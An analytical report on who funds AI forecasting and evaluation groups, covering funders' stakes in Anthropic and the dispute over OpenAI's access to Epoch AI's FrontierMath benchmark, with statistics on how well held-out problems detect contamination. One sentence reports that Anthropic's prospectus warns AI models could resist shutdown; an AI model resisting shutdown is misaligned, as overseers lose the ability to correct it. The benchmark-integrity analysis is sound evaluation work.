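Abramovitch replied that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume that they overrate it. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the institute's claims are false. A staff member at Founders Pledge, a charity that has also made forecasting grants, agreed that enthusiasm for forecasting had exceeded the evidence but thought it was too early to judge the results. They doubted that paying for more precise forecasts was worthwhile, because they knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one. They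 saw more promise in helping institutions adopt the habits that forecasting requires, such as asking clear questions and discussing disagreements openly.

A forecaster at the Swift Centre called Coefficient Giving's strategy poor and complained that it favoured established organizations over more inventive small projects. The Swift Centre earns most of its money from clients, whereas the institute relies heavily on Coefficient Giving and defended the value of the research. Fear of losing a grant could explain this difference, but so could honest disagreement, and small projects would gain if Coefficient Giving spread its money more widely. The institute's chief executive also said that his field's impact had fallen far short of what he had hoped for, and that he was disappointed by how often experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

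Another commenter said that little of his defence would remain without the parts about AI, and that forecasting should therefore compete with other AI safety projects for money. He broadly agreed. Coefficient Giving had already made forecasters compete this way when it moved their grants to its AI fund.

### The case for a dominant funder

Most readers of public forecasts don't pay for them, so the likely alternatives to a philanthropist are AI companies and other clients, who choose the question and may keep the answer private. A representative of the Swift Centre said that it had helped AI developers make decisions but couldn't go into specifics. A group with general support can choose its own questions and publish the answers. Donations also make it easier to refuse money that carries a more direct conflict of interest. METR, for example, takes no money from AI developers.

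METR does this with many donors, so its example supports philanthropy in general more than dependence on one philanthropist. But a large funder can more easily cover most of a budget for years than twenty small ones can, which leaves researchers more time for research. It can also more easily back a project that nobody else takes seriously. Berger's example is MATS, a student side project when it received its first $250,000 grant in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 at a time. A chief executive naturally picks successes for an annual letter, but a committee of cautious donors might well have turned MATS down.

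Coefficient Giving also has a reason to want accurate forecasts. Its grantmakers often predict the results of their grants and check the predictions later, and it uses outside forecasts to decide what to fund. A flattering but wrong forecast could lead it to waste far more money than the forecast cost. But this incentive is weaker if the funder is less willing to change its mind. Berger warned in his letter against the "trap" of thinking that a funder has all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

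A grantee that contradicted its funder and still had its support renewed would be better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute comes close. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at around 1% or lower, which one critic of the institute called "ludicrous". Coefficient Giving spends heavily on preventing such a disaster, but still awarded the institute the $10.08 million in 2025, after the results were public. The institute's chief executive has since said he was surprised by how few experts in AI industry and policy expect the transformative effects that people in AI safety often discuss. Berger, by contrast, now sees continued fast progress as the default.

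This counts against the idea that the funder pays only for agreement. But the institute was reporting other people's beliefs, which is less risky than having its own staff tell the funder it is wrong. The institute also plans to recruit more forecasters who expect AI to transform the world, so that it can compare their record with that of people who expect slower change. This is a sound way to find out who is right, but it could also bring the average forecast closer to the funder's outlook, so readers will need each group's results separately.

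## How are the funders tied to AI developers?

Several people who fund AI forecasting have investments, relatives or former colleagues at Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both invested in the company in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president and now works at the company. The funders' ties to OpenAI are older, and most have ended.

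### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, so the grant bought no shares, but it came with a board seat for Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. He and one other board member were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and less from the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

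The announcement also disclosed close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president. Karnofsky's family tie is therefore now to one of OpenAI's main competitors.

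Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). His achievements there are hard to judge because, as a commenter noted in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, outsiders can rarely tell how a board would have acted without one of its members. Neither Moskovitz and Tuna nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

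### The investments in Anthropic

Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that this would let them put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

It is unclear which nonprofit holds the shares. Moskovitz has said they are "entirely in our foundation", while a spokesperson for the couple described the recipient to the New York Times only as an undisclosed nonprofit. Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing. Anthropic isn't named in the filing, but private investments are grouped into broad categories, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

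The size of the stake is also uncertain. Forbes estimated it at $500 million in November 2025, which would be about 0.13% of Anthropic at the $380 billion valuation the company reached the following February. Forbes later put the upper limit at 0.8%. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its stock market listing price in November 2026, so the stake could have been worth between $1.4 billion and $8.8 billion, ignoring any dilution from later funding rounds. The top of that range is nearly as much as the total assets Good Ventures reported.

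Moving the shares to a nonprofit means that Moskovitz and Tuna can't spend the profits on themselves. But they still have a philanthropic interest in Anthropic's success. They have said that they want to give away the vast majority of their fortune, and if the proceeds from the shares go to grants, they will be able to give away more when Anthropic does well.

The nonprofit could remove that interest too by selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments. This was harder while Anthropic was private. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders must now wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, and those with more than 0.5% of the company up to 365 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Once these restrictions end in 2027, the nonprofit will be able to choose whether to keep its shares.

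Tallinn's investment raises the same question for the groups SFF supports, such as METR and the AI Futures Project. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) counts him and Moskovitz among the founders and investors who are speeding up the AI industry while paying to manage its effects. If Tallinn still holds his shares, a rise in their price could also let him give more.

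FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, also invested $500 million in Anthropic. That tie ended when FTX's administrators sold the stake for $884 million and used the proceeds to repay customers.

### Karnofsky and Carlsmith at Anthropic

Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, left it for the Carnegie Endowment and later joined Anthropic. His hiring became public in February 2025. He then led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. People at the grantmaker may still trust his judgment about AI companies.

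Joe Carlsmith, one of the AI strategy specialists who left Coefficient Giving in 2025, joined Anthropic to work on the character of its Claude models. His decision to accept shares in the company led to an online debate. One critic argued that someone who might have to conclude that a model was unsafe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He said the shares could bias his judgment and give him a reason to want something bad for the world. But he thought the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he valued the security and freedom it would give him and his family. He decided to accept the shares but said he might give them up later.

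Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their shares to charity, doubted that refusing shares would make much difference. Their colleagues planned to donate to similar causes, so the employee would want Anthropic to succeed even without owning any shares. They also thought that living in Berkeley or San Francisco, surrounded by people with similar beliefs, distorted their judgment far more than the money did. Others replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and that a second source of bias is no reason to accept the first.

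The employee's argument about donations also applies to Moskovitz and Tuna. If donors can want a company to succeed because its success will help their favourite charities, giving the shares to charity doesn't make them neutral about the company.

Carlsmith's case is mainly a problem for Anthropic's own safety decisions, because he no longer helps choose which forecasters get grants. It would matter more for forecasting if grantmakers expected to work at Anthropic later and avoided funding research that might embarrass it. Two people's careers are too little evidence that this happens, and their former colleague Ajeya Cotra went to METR instead.

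### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*, and its shares began trading on November 19. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. The shares opened at $111.50 but had fallen below $83 by the following Tuesday, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

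Anthropic's listing could produce far more charitable money than this field has ever had. The company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A tenth of a percent of that would exceed all of Coefficient Giving's awards to Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches shares that employees donate. One employee said that early staff get three matching shares for each one they give, on up to half of their holding.

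Much of this money may arrive late or not at all. The founders can revoke their pledges, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell their shares. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, but many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The share price could also fall sharply before then.

Some of the money could go to groups that check Anthropic's work. The company's revised scaling policy recommends that AI developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits most likely to do the reviewing, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore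 still depend on donors who do. Transformer is itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving.

METR does not accept donations from AI developers' employees, including gifts made at an employee's direction. The ban therefore covers employees' gifts through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Many wealthy people give this way, and the charity is formally the donor even though the employee directed the gift.

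The rule is less clear for pooled funds, whose managers decide where the money goes. Transformer expects Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation, which both advise large donors, to receive money from Anthropic's employees. METR lists both among its supporters. An employee who gives to a Longview fund without mentioning METR hasn't directed any money to METR, even if some ends up there. METR could ask pooled funds to exclude Anthropic employees' donations from their grants to METR, but a fund can do so on paper by paying METR with other donors' money and using the employees' money elsewhere.

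METR can be strict because it has other donors. It announced $71 million in new commitments over about six months in 2026, according to Protos. For a smaller forecasting group, a few Anthropic employees might be the only realistic alternative to Coefficient Giving, and refusing their donations would leave the group more dependent on that one funder.

New donors could reduce that dependence. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July 2026 that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but that he didn't expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant. But even a hundred new donors would be less independent of one another than they appear if they all held Anthropic shares, because their budgets would rise and fall together and they would share an interest in the company.

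### Which way would these ties push a forecast?

A funder with Anthropic shares has a financial reason to like forecasts of fast progress, because investors will pay more for an AI company if they expect AI to do most office work by 2030 rather than 2050. Anthropic's plans also depend on rapid growth. It has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, while its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, according to The Tech Portal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

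But lawmakers can read the same forecasts, and if they think dangerous systems are only a few years away, they have more reason to restrict them. Suppose investors see a 40% chance that AI will automate most AI research by 2028. They would value a company at $1.5 trillion if this happens and $0.7 trillion if it doesn't, so today it is worth

0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = $1.02 trillion.

After reading a new forecast, they believe the chance is 50%, which raises the company's value to $1.10 trillion. The forecast also raises the chance, from zero to *r*, of a law that would halve that value. The company is then worth 1.10 × (1 − 0.5*r*) trillion dollars, which is less than before the forecast if *r* is above about 15%. With these invented numbers, shareholders gain from the forecast unless it makes strict regulation considerably more likely. A law could also help a company if it hurt its competitors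 more.

The direction of the bias is easier to predict if forecasts of how fast AI will advance are separated from forecasts of how dangerous it will be. A shareholder would generally like people to believe that AI will soon be very capable and that its developers can keep it under control. Anthropic's prospectus roughly fits this. Mowshowitz found that it mentions threats to humanity's survival only briefly and plays down the danger. It does warn investors that AI models could resist being shut down, and about 80 of its 261 main pages cover risk factors, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The page count is weak evidence of candour, however, because companies list risks at length partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

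A foundation that works on AI risk has a different interest, because its work looks more important if AI is both near and dangerous. If the foundation also holds Anthropic shares, both interests favor forecasts that powerful AI will come soon, but its financial interest favors forecasts that the danger is low. For readers who worry about these ties, a funded forecast that powerful AI will come soon therefore warrants more suspicion than one that puts a high probability on human extinction.

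Even then, the shares may not have caused the funder's belief. In 2017, four years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy was already planning for the possibility of transformative AI within 20 years. People who expect AI to become powerful soon have reason both to buy shares in AI companies and to pay for research on the risks. They would probably fund many of the same forecasters even if they had never bought the shares.

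Comparisons between companies are a simpler case. Someone who owns part of Anthropic and none of OpenAI benefits when a public chart ranks Claude first, and the risk of regulation doesn't offset that benefit unless Claude's lead alarms lawmakers. Other researchers could also detect bias in these comparisons by rerunning the tests.

The uncertainty about direction also makes people with a stake harder to believe. In the debate over Carlsmith's shares, one participant suggested that a warning about AI is more convincing when it costs the speaker money. Another thought such a warning might persuade colleagues at Anthropic, who know what it would cost. It works badly with the public, because many people assume that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

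### The claim that these ties serve Anthropic

In a September 2026 post on X that drew nearly five million views, the writer Kevin Bass accused the funders of using METR to benefit Anthropic. He argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, that these organizations support METR, and that METR then gives Anthropic favourable safety reviews. He also claimed that money from the same source pays for alarming journalism about AI, and that this journalism raises the value of the shares. He called for Congress to investigate. Protos reported the claims but did not check whether they were true.

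Moskovitz replied that he gets no personal benefit from the shares, and Berger said the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, so neither reply answers the concern that the couple's giving could grow with Anthropic's value.

Bass's argument is weaker for METR. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on METR's list of supporters, although the list is incomplete. METR also criticized Anthropic in its May 2026 review of the company's risk report, both for summarizing a staff survey in a way that counted a missing answer as a "no" and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. A group that wanted to protect Anthropic could have left out both points, though this is only one review.

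Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her group wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, which would be very costly for Anthropic. But a funder with no shares in Anthropic might also reject her group because it thought a pause was unachievable or a mistake. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how Coefficient Giving treated similar proposals that posed no threat to Anthropic.

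Karnofsky has argued for policies that help AI companies reduce risks without slowing down. Critics consider this motivated reasoning by someone at a company that would lose from a slowdown. The position is also reasonable for someone who thinks careless companies would overtake a careful one. If the critics are right, the bias may affect which remedies people consider realistic more than it affects their forecasts.

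Coefficient Giving manages its staff's conflicts mainly through internal disclosure. Each grant investigator, the employee who examines a proposal, keeps a list of relevant relationships and financial interests and updates it at least once a year. Coefficient Giving says the list covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. Under an earlier version of the policy, described by Open Philanthropy, the legal team decided which conflicts needed action. The investigator might have to tell the people approving the grant, accept an independent review or withdraw from the decision.

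Open Philanthropy used to publish these relationships, as it did with the OpenAI grant. In August 2017, five months after announcing that grant, it generally stopped doing so and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason. The policy also argues that excluding everyone its investigators know would mean missing some of the best grants. That is a good reason to let investigators handle proposals from people they know, but it doesn't justify withholding the relationships from readers.

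These rules address an individual's tie to a particular applicant. If an investigator's best friend runs a forecasting group, a colleague can take over. But every investigator works for the main donors, so if those donors have an interest in Anthropic, no colleague is in a better position to decide.

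## What happened between Epoch AI, OpenAI and FrontierMath?

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build the FrontierMath benchmark and owned the problems on which Epoch later tested OpenAI's models. The public learned about the funding on the day OpenAI announced a record score, and learned a month later that OpenAI could see most of the solutions. Epoch apologized for the secrecy. Nobody has produced good evidence that OpenAI trained its models on the problems, but Epoch's main safeguard could have missed a fairly large unfair advantage.

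### From the pilot to the apology

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached a deal with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems.

Epoch presented FrontierMath in a November 2024 paper that didn't mention OpenAI. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems. The benchmark appealed partly because its problems were new and unpublished, so they couldn't have been in a model's training data.

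On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems. On the same day, Epoch released a fifth version of its paper with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch didn't mention that OpenAI had the problems and solutions.

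In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch had not told the contributing mathematicians about its partnership with OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to much of the benchmark and wrote that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership. Epoch published the main terms of the deal later that month.

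By then the press was covering the dispute. Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*, quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who accused OpenAI of presenting o3 in a way that made the company look closer to human-level AI than it was. He also wanted OpenAI to explain how much it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly.

### The terms of the deal

FrontierMath was commissioned work, meaning that a client paid for it under contract. OpenAI ordered 300 problems and owned all of them. The other terms were as follows:

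- OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. For those 50 it would get the problems but not the solutions.
- Epoch could test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor.
- Epoch was free to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work.

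OpenAI also agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. A company could keep that promise and still use the benchmark to choose between versions of a model, which would raise the model's score without training on the problems.

Epoch therefore had editorial independence over the test results but not over the disclosure of who had paid for the test.

### Late disclosure and uninformed contributors

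Critics complained that Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's role too late, that it had failed to inform its contributors, that OpenAI had access its competitors lacked, and that this access might have inflated OpenAI's scores. Epoch has largely conceded the complaints about disclosure and contributors.

Before the November announcement, Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to name the company, but received it only shortly before o3 launched. Epoch could have postponed the announcement or negotiated better terms at the start. Instead, OpenAI controlled the timing of the disclosure, and the secrecy lasted until the day OpenAI got the most publicity from the benchmark.

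The December footnote also didn't disclose that OpenAI had the answers, which matters more than its sponsorship of the test. Sponsorship might make readers a little more cautious about OpenAI's score, but readers who know it had the answers will want to know how it used them.

The contract is a poor excuse for not telling the mathematicians, because Epoch AI could have said that an AI company was involved without naming it. Epoch admitted that many of them didn't know and that it should have told them more systematically. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and according to the LessWrong post, most of them believed only Epoch would use their work.

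Some contributors might have refused if they had known about OpenAI's role. A company can use a hard benchmark to improve its models by trying many variants and keeping the ones that score best. A mathematician who wanted to warn the public about AI progress might not want to speed it up. Other contributors may have been happy to work for OpenAI, but they didn't get to choose either.

Epoch's defence of the deal itself is stronger. Paying specialists to write hundreds of original problems is expensive, clients normally own the work they commission, and Epoch argued that industry sponsors make a benchmark more useful to the field. But Epoch could have had these benefits without keeping the sponsor secret, and it has since promised to disclose such arrangements.

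### Did exclusive access help OpenAI?

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. It can test every new version of a model on those problems and study the failures. Its competitors have to wait for Epoch to test their models, and they can't see the private problems without OpenAI's permission.

It is hard to tell how much this helps. In May 2026 a Google system set a new record on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, by solving 23 of 48 problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), the paper that presents the system, describes a blind test in which Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The paper also notes that the system had no limit on how much text it could generate or how often it could call its underlying models, so it had an advantage over models that Epoch tested under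 its usual limits.

The result shows that a company can reach first place without seeing the problems. OpenAI could still gain a few points from its access, which can be enough to change which company ranks first.

### Why OpenAI reported 25% for o3 and Epoch about 10%

After OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored higher, between 15% and 19%, according to Crouse in *OpenAI’s o3*. The gap between Epoch's o3 score and OpenAI's made the suspicion of inflated scores look more plausible, but the tests differed in at least three other ways.

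OpenAI had changed o3 between December and April. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the released model was better optimized for speed and everyday use than the demonstration version. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate test of abstract reasoning, independently found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview.

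Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, had said that o3 scored above 25% with "aggressive" use of computing power while answering. OpenAI's published results also included a lower-bound score, according to Dataconomy's *A o3 da OpenAI reivindicou 25 o teste independente diz tente 10* (2025). Extra computing power allows longer reasoning or more attempts, and both can raise a score. GPT-5 Pro, a later model, solved six problems in each of Epoch's two runs on Tier 4 but eight different problems in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI may also have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work.

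Epoch's own limit on how much text a model could process per problem was fairly tight at the time. In November 2025 Epoch raised it tenfold because models were increasingly exceeding it.

**The problems.** OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. This probably can't explain the gap by itself. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If all 180 were also in the larger set, and o3 had failed every one of the other 110, its score would still have been

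45 / 290 ≈ 15.5%.

The model version and computing budget therefore probably account for much of the difference, even if no answers leaked. An OpenAI researcher also denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o3's development. He said OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after fixing its training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. If that's true, OpenAI couldn't have inflated the December score by training on the problems or by choosing the version that scored best on them. The denial appears in a timeline by the Effective Altruism Forum user bruce. The timeline also includes a statement by Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, that he believed OpenAI's score but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test.

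o3's 25% score could give the wrong impression even if it was accurate. Customers couldn't use the model and settings behind it, and public models took a long time to catch up on Epoch's test. As of September 2025, the best was GPT-5 at 24.83%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). The score also didn't mean that o3 could do a quarter of a research mathematician's work, since some FrontierMath problems were closer in difficulty to those in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

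### How much can 50 held-out problems reveal?

Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that Epoch already had a holdout set. Glazer clarified that Epoch was still developing the set, so nobody had used it to check o3's December score.

A holdout is a way to check whether seeing the solutions gives a company an advantage. If there is no advantage, the company's model should do about equally well on the problems with shared solutions and the held-out ones, provided that both groups are equally hard. A much higher score on the shared problems would be suspicious.

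Chance also produces gaps, however, and 50 problems is a small sample. Suppose a model's true score is 25%. The difference between its scores on 50 held-out problems and 250 shared ones has a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 percentage points. By the usual standard of two standard errors, only a gap of more than about 13 points would count as evidence of an advantage.

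If access to the solutions raised the model's score on the 250 shared problems from 25% to 33%, its overall score would rise to almost 32%, which could be enough to take first place. Epoch would usually attribute the 8-point gap between the shared problems and the others to chance. A real advantage would have to be about 19 points for Epoch to detect it 80% of the time.

Adding more shared problems would barely help, because the 50 held-out problems alone produce a standard error of 6.1 points. Splitting the 300 problems evenly would reduce the standard error to 5 points. To detect gaps of more than 5 points, Epoch would need about 600 problems in each group, or 1,200 in total, which is four times the number commissioned.

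The economist Paul Romer raised a more basic objection in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. OpenAI would receive the 50 held-out problems without their solutions, but it could pay mathematicians to solve them, so he called the holdout an illusion. He also predicted that OpenAI wouldn't let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch published its own result three months later, and the score was much lower than OpenAI's. But this doesn't resolve Romer's objection to the holdout, because OpenAI could see the problems in that test too.

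### Results from the later holdouts

Epoch gave Tier 4, an extension of FrontierMath that OpenAI commissioned, a better holdout. Tier 4 has 50 research-level problems, and Epoch made two of them public. OpenAI has the problems and solutions for 28 of the other 48. Epoch keeps both the problems and the solutions for the remaining 20, so OpenAI could not hire mathematicians to solve them.

In the easier Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That post and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* give separate scores for two OpenAI models:

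| Model | Part of the benchmark | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did far better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see, which is the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. Epoch concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting by GPT-5.2 Pro, meaning unusually good performance on the particular problems OpenAI had. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions. The standard error for groups of these sizes is about 7.6 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Epoch reported that neither this gap nor GPT-5.4 Pro's gap on Tier 4 was statistically significant.

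The large Tier 4 gaps may also mean that the held-out problems are easier, which could hide an advantage OpenAI's models have on the other 28. Epoch could check this by comparing OpenAI's models with those of a company that has seen none of the problems. If a Google model also scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems, the likely explanation would be that they are easier. If it scored 50 points higher, OpenAI's smaller gap would suggest that its models had some help with the problems it owns.

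Holdouts also depend on data security. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by entering the problems on the ChatGPT website, so even the held-out ones passed through OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could in principle recover them, although it would have to deliberately break Epoch's trust. Other developers can also receive problems when Epoch tests their models. Epoch tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another company's servers for data security, which is possible only if the developer lets others host its model.

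### The errors and OpenAI's 2026 audit

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. In *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it promised corrected scores after a thorough human review.

Epoch released version 2 on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it had corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4.

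If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model loses a point for solving it correctly. The corrections raised all the models' scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors may have distorted o3's scores too, since both OpenAI and Epoch tested it on uncorrected problems. They also weaken the early holdout comparisons. If the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see contained more of the errors, that could partly explain why scores were higher on the held-out problems.

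Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 projects for OpenAI. OpenAI therefore paid for checks on a benchmark that it owned and on which it competed with other companies. It had a legitimate reason to do so, because wrong answers made the benchmark less useful to everyone, and Epoch needed someone to pay for the specialists' time.

This kind of audit could still favour one company by accident. If the reviewers looked for errors mainly where an OpenAI model disagreed with the official answer, they would find many of the errors that had lowered OpenAI's scores but miss some that had lowered only Google's or Anthropic's. Human review of each flag would prevent false corrections, but it wouldn't find unflagged errors. The rankings were broadly similar, so any such effect was probably small.

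### GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which matches solving 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounded the score to 98% and described the test as saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Later that month Astra solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

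Access to the solutions can't explain a score this high. OpenAI had 28 of the original private Tier 4 problems. Unless Epoch has since given it more, at least 13 of the 41 problems in the corrected version were held out from OpenAI, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of those. OpenAI's access might have mattered when models solved a quarter of the problems, but it barely affects the conclusion that Astra can solve nearly all of them.

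OpenAI's comparison with its competitors was less solid. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, while Astra's stayed the same. The drop to 78% amounts to only four of the 41 problems, but it raised Astra's lead from about 10 points to about 20.

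OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. It had also briefly lowered the score of its own older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 83% to 80.5%, so the changes didn't only hurt a competitor. But anyone who read the announcement while the lowered scores were posted would have gotten an exaggerated idea of Astra's lead, and OpenAI could have caused this without seeing any FrontierMath solutions.

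### Benchmarks without an answer key

Epoch's newer mathematics benchmarks avoid some of these problems because they use questions that no one has solved. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch writes verifiers, which are programs that check whether a proposed solution works. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch charges for access to the verifiers and has committed to offering it uniformly, with no company getting exclusive access. OpenAI is a client here too, but it can no longer prevent its competitors from getting access. Poorer competitors are still at a disadvantage because companies that pay can check their attempts privately.

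A second benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, has 68 problems, none of which had a known solution as of August 2026. Epoch had no secret answers to share with a sponsor when it launched the benchmark. But people will publish solutions as AI models or mathematicians find them, and later models will eventually be trained on them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* therefore proposes comparing models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

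## Who buys research from forecasting groups, and on what terms?

AI developers, governments, investors and other businesses buy research from forecasting groups. Epoch AI has worked for all four kinds of client. METR has a small contract with the European AI Office but refuses money from AI companies. Clients can affect research more directly than donors, because a contract can set the question, the deadline and who may read the answer.

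### Epoch AI's clients

Epoch AI publishes a list of its collaborations and consultations, but the list doesn't include fees or distinguish paid commissions from joint projects.

| Type | Client | Work |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | OpenAI | FrontierMath (2024/25); FrontierMath data audit and a verifier for open problems (2026) |
| | Google DeepMind | Joint report (2024/25); model evaluations (2025); test of its AI co-mathematician (2026) |
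| | xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| | Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| Governments | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations (2024/25) |
| | EU AI Office | Technical consultations (2026) |
| | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (UK) | Short analysis of generations of AI chips (2025) |
| Investors | Bridgewater Associates' AIA Labs | Consultations (2025/26) |
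| | Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on trends in reinforcement learning (2025) |
| Other industry | EPRI | Joint report on the energy demand of AI training (2024/25) |
| | Blitzy | Software engineering evaluations (2025) |
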